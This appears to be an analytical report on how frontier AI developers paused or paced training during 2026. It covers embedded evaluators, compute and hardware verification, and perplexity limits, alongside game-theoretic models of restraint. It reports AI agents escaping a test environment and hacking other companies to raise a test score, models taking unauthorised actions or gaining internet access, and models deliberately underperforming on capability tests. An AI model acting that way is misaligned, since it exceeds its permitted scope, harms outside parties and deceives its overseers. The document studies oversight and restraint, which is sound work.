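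The change also showed how little the original promise had constrained Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical newsletter article from June, noted that the company had since raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's and filed to go public. Rapid growth could have hidden a loss of trust, but evidently not one large enough to deter investors.

Yet Anthropic was apparently holding back a model at the time. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it began to sacrifice some of its lead for safety. A developer may be more or less cautious than its pledges suggest.

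### Pauses after the summer's accidents

In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

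Employees soon sought a more general way to slow down. Stan (2026) reported on 28 July, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government for the means to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories, who later numbered more than 1,200, wanted Washington to back an international framework and acknowledged that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

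Employees who publicly criticise their employer's strategy normally take a risk, which could make a letter like this a credible sign of their views. But Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, which suggests that OpenAI's staff risked little by signing. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down together, but weaker evidence of whether their employers would slow down without one.

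OpenAI gave details of its own pause on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

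OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. It reported significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that new monitoring would increase the computing power used by the monitored activity by 20 percent. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) notes that Altman called for shared safety standards across the industry while OpenAI acted alone. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

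*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a pause in training. It had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that each team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping altogether. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a day after it disclosed the pause.

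### The September essay and OpenAI's second pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry on 12 September to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group might take over the whole internet.

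Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one of them without waiting for others. It would admit *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's (see the section on checking rivals). The other steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training.

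Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but their endorsements differed. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes did not commit him to any particular policy. He also reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Hassabis thought the direction was right but wanted to work through the details.

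None of them had by then named a forthcoming model that would be delayed as a result, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Nor had they said whether slowing down meant an extra week of testing or six months between generations of models. Altman did postpone OpenAI's public share offering, a delay that was likely to be expensive. But postponing an offering doesn't necessarily slow research, and a company may have other reasons to wait.

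David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour established companies. He was in effect asking them to prove their sincerity by giving something up. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed AI safety, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. In China, the essay had the opposite effect from what Amodei wanted. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called it a "Cold War tactic".

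OpenAI paused again eight days after the essay, suspending training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

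Before that pause ended, OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers and rivals could see a cancelled release more easily than a change to a training schedule. The gap in OpenAI's range was short, however, because by early December its flagship was the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

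### Two announcements on 30 November

Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. It had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the company's model weights and improve the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. Security incidents had prompted every pause of the summer and autumn, but Amodei said that none had prompted this one.

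Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic had also put off the full internal use of one frontier model and had recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others.

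Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much this slowed Anthropic. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which models how AI progress speeds up. The group estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can begin the run in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model understates the effect a little. He expects a larger effect from Anthropic's new waiting period before a model helps to build its successors (see the section on what happens when one developer pulls ahead), if the company keeps to it throughout the period of fastest progress.

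If Lifland is right, the delay is a weak costly signal, because an opportunist could have accepted the same delay. Anthropic's share price is weak evidence either way. It rose about 10 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was about to join a major stock index.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared limits on how far AI capabilities may exceed those of people (see the section on checking rivals). They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Altman admitted in a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*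 (2026), that this was "not a natural position" for someone who loved technological acceleration.

One promise was that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. This promise does not depend on what rivals do, but only OpenAI would decide whether a system broke it. The company made a more concrete sacrifice by publishing its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though competitors could use the information.

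The leaders of other companies supported new rules without announcing delays of their own. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation". It also reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

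### What the others released meanwhile

Rivals did not visibly slow down when OpenAI or Anthropic did. The table lists some models that companies announced or released during each period. The dates for Anthropic come from Tech Trenches, and the others come from the Hindustan Times (Meta), 9to5Mac (xAI), Bloomberg (DeepSeek), SiliconANGLE (Xiaomi), 9to5Google (Gemini 4 Argon) and Freedom Bunker (Google's later models).

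| Slowdown in 2026 | New models in the same period |
|---|---|
| August: OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August), DeepSeek's experimental V4 Flash (21 August) |
| 20 September to 1 October: OpenAI pauses again | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
| October and November: OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postpones pretraining | Four Gemini 4 models from Google (mid-October to 18 November), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |

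Releases even seem to have sped up after the September endorsements. Amar Ujala's count of major American models works out to about 0.8 a week until early October and two a week over the next six weeks.

Release dates are weak evidence about restraint, though, because a company finishes training a model some time before customers can use it. Google probably did most of the work on Gemini 4 Argon before OpenAI's September pause began. A rival that wanted to respond to the pause would have postponed its next training run, and outsiders would not see the effect for months. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

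### A race to the top, or a pause nobody can see

Amodei believes that good practice spreads without a treaty through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In the second part of his essay, he gives hiring as an example. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in it after a few candidates do so. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

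The best evidence for his view is Altman's response on 12 September, when OpenAI promised within hours to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. But a company will copy a practice to attract recruits only if it gains more from the recruits than it loses by adopting the practice. Evaluators need desks, laptops and some staff time, whereas a company that pauses for long could lose its market position. A developer might therefore copy every easy safeguard its rival adopts and still train its next model as fast as before.

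Mowshowitz raises two other doubts. The first is that Anthropic, in order to lead by example, is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to join both races. The second is that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much its safety practices matter to them, giving rivals a false impression of what recruits want. He thinks the practices that spread this way are usually good, but that Anthropic's own standards are still much too low.

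Critics of the November delay have a different complaint, which is that outsiders cannot verify it. Tech Trenches says nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to go ahead. These critics also argue that Anthropic postponed only work that outsiders couldn't see, while still releasing everything it could sell that quarter. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

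The same article includes some evidence on the other side. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the article's writer accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The disclosure doesn't establish how firm the original date was or whether the company would have needed the time anyway. Anthropic had also paused the general release of some newer models, so the claim that the slowdown affected only work outsiders couldn't see is too strong.

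### Whether one slowdown led to another

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone, which no developer would do in a simple prisoner's dilemma. All the pauses in training between July and October followed a company's own accidents or worrying test results. The companies may care about more than profit, but a company whose agents break into other businesses also has selfish reasons to stop and repair its defences, whatever its rivals do. The pauses are better evidence that developers will stop to deal with their own accidents than that they will hold back because of a shared danger.

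OpenAI's August pause may not have caused Anthropic's, even though the two came close together. Each company had discovered its own agents attacking outsiders and faced the same public alarm, which would be enough to explain both pauses. The September endorsements also had a common background. Berkowitz points to the approaching midterm elections and growing pressure in Congress for a crackdown. Executives who expected new rules had good reason to support a version they could accept, whether or not a competitor had done so first.

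Most of the pauses were also too short to test whether rivals would reciprocate. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, hardly long enough for a rival to learn of it, decide to match it and show that it had done so. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is a better test, because investors could read about it in October and it was due to last until at least January. Ya Libnan collected statements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft at the end of November, and none included a matching delay. The rivals may still have slowed down in private, or sped up to exploit the opening, without outsiders knowing.

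OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the one clear case of a company following another, since Altman said openly that he was adopting Amodei's idea. No developer has yet said that it postponed a training run because a rival had postponed one. If Anthropic extends its delay in January and a competitor then postpones a run without a new accident to explain it, that would be much stronger evidence that one developer's restraint can lead another to do the same.

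## Checking what rivals are doing

A developer that postpones a training run can lead others to do the same only if they can see the delay, and rivals can't respond to secret racing until they discover it. Developers learn about each other mainly from released models, which may have existed for months before release. A larger group can tolerate less of this monitoring lag, as explained in the section on the number of developers. The tolerable lag also depends on how dangerous racing is.

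### How much delay restraint can survive

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed monitoring lag, L, to their two-firm model. Each firm sees its own progress immediately but sees its rival's only after L, when the rival deploys its new AI model. An AI model earns profits and creates danger only once it is deployed. Both firms follow the grim trigger, but each can respond only to what it has seen.

The result depends on the same two cutoffs as before. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, however short the lag. If it is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing however long the lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even against a rival that never responds. If the effective hazard is between the cutoffs and the hazard itself is below the upper one, they can sustain pacing only if the lag, L, is no longer than a limit, L*.

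To find L*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate what a firm gains by racing while its rival still believes that both are pacing. Relative to the firm's profit when its hidden progress first reaches the market, the value of cheating is

B(L) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>L</sup> e<sup>−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)</sup> ds + e<sup>β(1 − g)L</sup> ∫<sub>L</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)</sup> ds,

where Λ(s) is the total hazard accumulated by time s. The first integral covers the period before the rival finds out, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), and L* is the lag at which the two values are equal.

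With the earlier numbers (r = 3, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2), pacing is worth 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.8, cheating is worth about 0.435 − 0.078e<sup>−2.3L</sup>, which reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.35. The table gives the limits on L for other hazards and converts the limits into calendar time in two ways.

| Constant hazard per unit | L* | If one unit is ten years | If one unit is one year |
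|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | No lag | No lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 10.5 months | 1 month |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years | 7 months |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | Any lag | Any lag |

The ten-year unit gives generous limits because everything in that example changes slowly, and a firm's own racing adds only 20 percent a year to its profits. If profits, discounting, safety research and hazards all moved ten times as fast, firms could tolerate only a tenth of the lag. Neither column is a forecast, but the comparison shows why a lag that is harmless in a slow industry could lead firms to abandon restraint in a fast one.

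Late punishment is weak because it doesn't undo the lead the cheating firm has gained. A firm that races unseen for a time L gets (1 − g)L ahead. Once its rival notices, both race at full speed and the gap stays the same. At a hazard of 0.8 and a lag of 3.5 years, the cheating firm earns about 19 percent more than it would in a level race, for as long as no disaster occurs. Pacing is worth 4.00 times annual profit. Cheating is worth 3.57 times annual profit if the rival notices at once, 3.73 with a one-year lag, and 4.10 with a five-year lag.

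Real developers differ from these firms in two ways. They can use an unreleased model to speed up their own research, so a hidden lead may grow instead of staying constant, which would shorten the tolerable lag. But an unreleased model can also cause accidents, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so a developer that cheats takes on some of the danger before it earns anything.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, which means that good monitoring makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

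### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators to shorten the lag, because someone inside a developer can see a model before customers do. METR tried a limited version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing.

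METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it highly robust. It assessed whole companies rather than single models and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, so a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by releasing nothing. The report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, so even a clear sign of racing would have reached rivals two or three months late.

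The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact non-public facts or withdraw from the pilot without anyone announcing it. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. A rival would need those comparisons to judge whether another developer was pulling ahead.

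Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow the decisions that govern them and speak directly to employees. In October, the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

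Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, something rivals would very much like to know. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it even with full access.

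OpenAI announced its own programme with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they receive the internal material each evaluation needs, such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the company's own researchers. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the limits of its work.

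None of those assignments involves measuring how fast OpenAI is advancing. In September, Altman had promised access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also thinks the programme falls short of the pledge. So even in the clearest case of one developer copying another's safety practice, OpenAI has copied Anthropic only partly.

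A developer could deceive embedded evaluators by moving work to teams or computers they never see. Six people can't watch a whole company, and assessors with narrow assignments have little reason to look elsewhere. Private interviews would help, because a large secret training run needs many engineers and any of them might mention it. METR asked developers in October to allow such interviews. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for discussions with employees and for attestation, so particular people would at least have to take part in any lie to an assessor.

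The evaluators' independence is a weaker point. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic pays Accenture while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions in the pilot. An evaluator who reported that a developer was secretly racing would risk losing access to that developer and perhaps to others. The external auditors that the White House has asked for might be in a stronger position (see the section on domestic law).

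### Counting computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than research ideas, and a large training run needs a lot of it. The total number of operations in a run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed it achieves, and the running time. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An inspector who knows those four numbers can check whether a run stayed below an agreed limit without learning how the developer trained the model.

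Cloud companies already measure how much computing power Anthropic and OpenAI rent, so they could report it quickly. Google and xAI run their own data centres, so an outside inspector would have to measure theirs. New capacity is slow to build and hard to hide, so rivals get early warning of a big expansion.

It is much harder to see what the chips are being used for. Suppose a developer has promised to use no more than 30 percent of its chips for training and the rest to serve customers. If it moves another 10 percent of its chips to training, it speeds up the run by a third, and its chip count and electricity bill may stay the same. It could also split one large run into several smaller ones or rent chips through another company. An inspector would need job records to catch this, which the developer usually controls.

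Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that better training methods could eventually make computations below a fixed threshold dangerous. Developers would have to lower the threshold from time to time and agree on how quickly methods were improving. Someone would also need to look for uncounted chips. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, with intelligence agencies searching for hidden sites. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would go undetected, but doubt that this would matter much for the most powerful models.

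### Chips that report on themselves

Records from a chip could be more trustworthy than records from its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, which holds an AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and it signs statements about the chip's work with a private key. Guarantee processors in thousands of devices can combine their statements into a single claim, such as that a model took less than a certain number of operations to train. The exact number and the training method stay secret. If anyone opens the enclosure, the device erases its key and can no longer sign anything.

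The same device could prove roughly where a chip is, or that a model scored below a limit on a capability test. The test results would be easier to manipulate, because a developer could train the model to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues consider this a very difficult open problem. FlexHEGs could in principle report almost immediately, making the monitoring lag very short.

A government or company might also evade these checks by corrupting the factory that makes the devices, diverting devices to a secret data centre, tampering with installed devices or stockpiling ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors from rival blocs watch production and test a random sample of finished devices in detail. If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand, their chance of detecting a batch of compromised devices would be about 10 percent for a batch of 100, 63 percent for 1,000 and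 over 99 percent for 5,000. Sampling therefore works better against a large secret training run than against the theft of a finished model, which might require only one compromised device.

A cheat might also claim that some chips had broken or disappeared in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device could need a regularly renewed licence to operate, so that missing chips would stop working. None of this could be ready quickly. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Developers would also still own large numbers of chips without the device.

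Aarne and Petrie also ask when two states would keep an agreement that flexHEGs verified. They give mutual compliance a value of 1, and both a lost race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let U be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay if

U(1 − d)w < 1.

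If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74. Fast detection should keep w close to one half, because the other side can start racing before the cheat has gained much. If d is above 1 − 1/U, or one third in this example, even certain victory would not justify cheating. (The paper prints 1/U for this last threshold, which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

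The value of 1.5 assumes that states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. Shareholders are more likely to value each extra dollar equally. If two companies share a market and the winner takes all of it, winning is worth 2, and w must stay below 0.56. With five equal companies, winning is worth 5, and the limit falls to 0.22, just above the one-in-five chance each would have in an even race. By this reasoning, companies would need much faster detection than states, or a greater fear of disaster.

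FlexHEGs could also enforce limits by blocking forbidden work, but Aarne and Petrie think this might be less stable than verification alone. If a cheat found a way around the limits, the honest parties may take much longer to remove the limits from their own chips, whereas under verification alone everyone's chips can still run anything, so victims of cheating can respond immediately. The disadvantage of verification alone is that an agreement could collapse overnight into a race with a great deal of unused computing power. Aarne and Petrie think trust might recover after a small violation if the cheat temporarily accepted more intrusive inspections, an option the grim trigger doesn't allow.

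### A common yardstick

Even perfect inspectors need something to measure. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on *perplexity* and other measurements. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal. A model's log-perplexity on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. A lower number means better prediction. At a log-perplexity of 0.7, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

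Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, although he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to commit not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone. One example is a replacement for the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. They would then agree on another limit. He argues that perplexity would remain meaningful no matter how much of the research was done by AI systems.

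A developer can calculate perplexity at any point during training, so rivals could use it to track progress long before a release without learning much about how the developer achieved it. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's publication of its own figures an excellent sign, but rivals have to trust those figures unless an evaluator repeats the measurement.

The figures are also hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total of 140 for −ln p. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.08, while one that uses 200 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.70 and appears to have reached the limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees answered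 that adjusting for this was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Measuring the total per word or per character would solve this part of the problem if everyone used the same text.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the essay, raises objections that are harder to fix. A developer could deliberately make perplexity worse while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. A limit on pretraining also would not restrict post-training, where developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, so two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in what they can do. Researchers would also keep discovering better methods, and a rival that stole them could end the slowdown suddenly.

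Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is harder to manipulate than most measures unless a developer sabotages it deliberately, but he agrees that limits on pretraining alone are not enough. An evaluator could make sabotage harder by testing the model on text the developer had never seen, though a developer might still escape detection by making the model slightly worse at predicting all text.

Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or, failing that, make developers wait before deploying new systems. A cap would slow research as well as the final training run. But a compulsory wait would keep new systems hidden for longer, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a longer lag makes cheating more attractive. To prevent this, evaluators would have to examine each system during the wait and tell rivals about it.

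### Inspection and secrets

Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem for decades. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal military secrets or weaknesses that a rival could use to attack. Sometimes no inspection can show enough for the rival to trust the agreement without putting the inspected state in too much danger. The states then make no agreement, even though both would prefer fewer weapons.

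Companies fear that inspections would expose them to copying rather than to attack. A rival that learned how a developer had trained its latest model could save months of research, so inspections meant to slow a race might help followers catch up. Such a leak may be harder to repair than a military one, because a state can move a missile that its rival has found, but a company can't make a competitor forget a better training method. But researchers who change employers already take many such ideas with them, so an inspection may reveal less than a developer claims.

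A trusted third party could see a developer's secrets and report only whether it had kept its promise. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could find anyone they would all trust to do this, which is one reason they propose hardware instead. Companies in the same country should find it easier, because they can make an evaluator sign a confidentiality contract and sue if it leaks. A state has no court to turn to if it believes an inspector has betrayed it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with METR, in which outsiders see METR's evidence and reasoned conclusions but not commercially sensitive details such as computing power or training information.

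For its November assessment, METR examined Anthropic's sensitive evidence and published its conclusions without revealing Anthropic's secrets. But a rival that doubted those conclusions could not check most of the important evidence itself, so it would have to rely on METR's judgment and independence. And the assessment was about risk, not about whether Anthropic had kept to a limit its rivals had also accepted.

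Checking would require less evidence if it covered only a cap on computing power. If several developers agreed to a cap, the same evaluator could work inside all of them and announce each month only whether each one had stayed below it. METR already has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so this arrangement could build on existing relationships. Developers would first have to agree on the cap and let the evaluator report a breach immediately, without their approval. This would be much harder across borders. A Chinese developer has little reason to trust an American nonprofit with its training records, and its government might forbid it to share them.

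### When information makes a race worse

Monitoring could still do harm. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disasters become more likely as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Both results can hold because they concern different kinds of information and different opportunities to respond.

In Armstrong's model, teams learn who is ahead but choose their safety levels only once, so a rival can't punish a leader for cutting corners or reward it for being careful. This information can therefore change how much risk a team takes, but it can't help the teams sustain a bargain.

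In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has sped up, and they can respond as long as no disaster has occurred. There is no finish line at which the winner takes everything. If a firm cheats by speeding up, its rival starts racing too, and earlier detection makes that happen sooner. Observing rivals can therefore deter a firm from speeding up at all, whereas in Armstrong's model the same information would scare a leader into taking more risks.

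Developers could try reporting only that they are below the agreed limit. Rivals would then know that they don't need to speed up, but not how close they are to overtaking the leader. Published perplexity values reveal both. However, benchmark scores already reveal a good deal about rank, so keeping the remaining details secret may do less good than Armstrong's model suggests.

Which model fits better depends mainly on how long developers expect the competition to last. If they expect to compete for years, they have time to respond to a breach, and faster monitoring should usually help. If they think whoever builds the next system will win for good, a threat to race afterwards will deter them little, and a leader that learns a rival is close may just skip its final tests.

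## What happens when one developer pulls ahead

When one developer is about to get so far ahead that its rivals can no longer respond effectively, they have a reason to act before then, even if the leader has kept every promise and plans no harm.

### The commitment problem

James Fearon explained this danger for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that two states could have divided, so some bargain should leave both better off than fighting. But a state that is about to become much stronger can't convincingly promise to keep the bargain once it can demand a better one. Its rival may attack now rather than bargain from a worse position later. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), found the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind several apparently different causes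 of war.

Suppose a leader and a follower divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in total. Benefits a year from now are worth δ times as much as benefits today, so this year's benefits make up 1 − δ of the total. In a confrontation, the winner takes everything. The leader would win with probability p this year and q next year, and the confrontation would reduce the follower's benefits by c.

If the follower acts now, it can expect 1 − p − c. If it waits, the leader can give it at most all of this year's benefits. Next year, the leader will have no reason to give it more than it could get by fighting then, so waiting is worth at most (1 − δ) + δ(1 − q − c). Acting now is better when

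δq − p > (1 − δ)c.

In words, the follower acts early when it is about to lose more bargaining power than the leader can make up for in advance.

Whether the follower acts can depend on how fast the leader gains, even if the leader ends up equally strong. Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 0.1 and p is one half, so the follower expects 0.4 from acting now. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent next year, the left side of the inequality is −0.005, which is below the right side of 0.01, and the follower will wait if it gets 85 percent of this year's benefits. The leader's chance can keep rising by five points a year until it reaches 80 percent, and a peaceful bargain exists every year. If it instead jumps to the same 80 percent in a single year, the left side is 0.22, which is above 0.01. The leader would have to give the follower about three times this year's total benefits to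 keep it waiting, so the follower acts.

A binding promise to give the follower 40 percent permanently would help both sides, because neither would need to fight. But after the jump, the follower could get only 10 percent by fighting, so the leader would offer only 10 percent.

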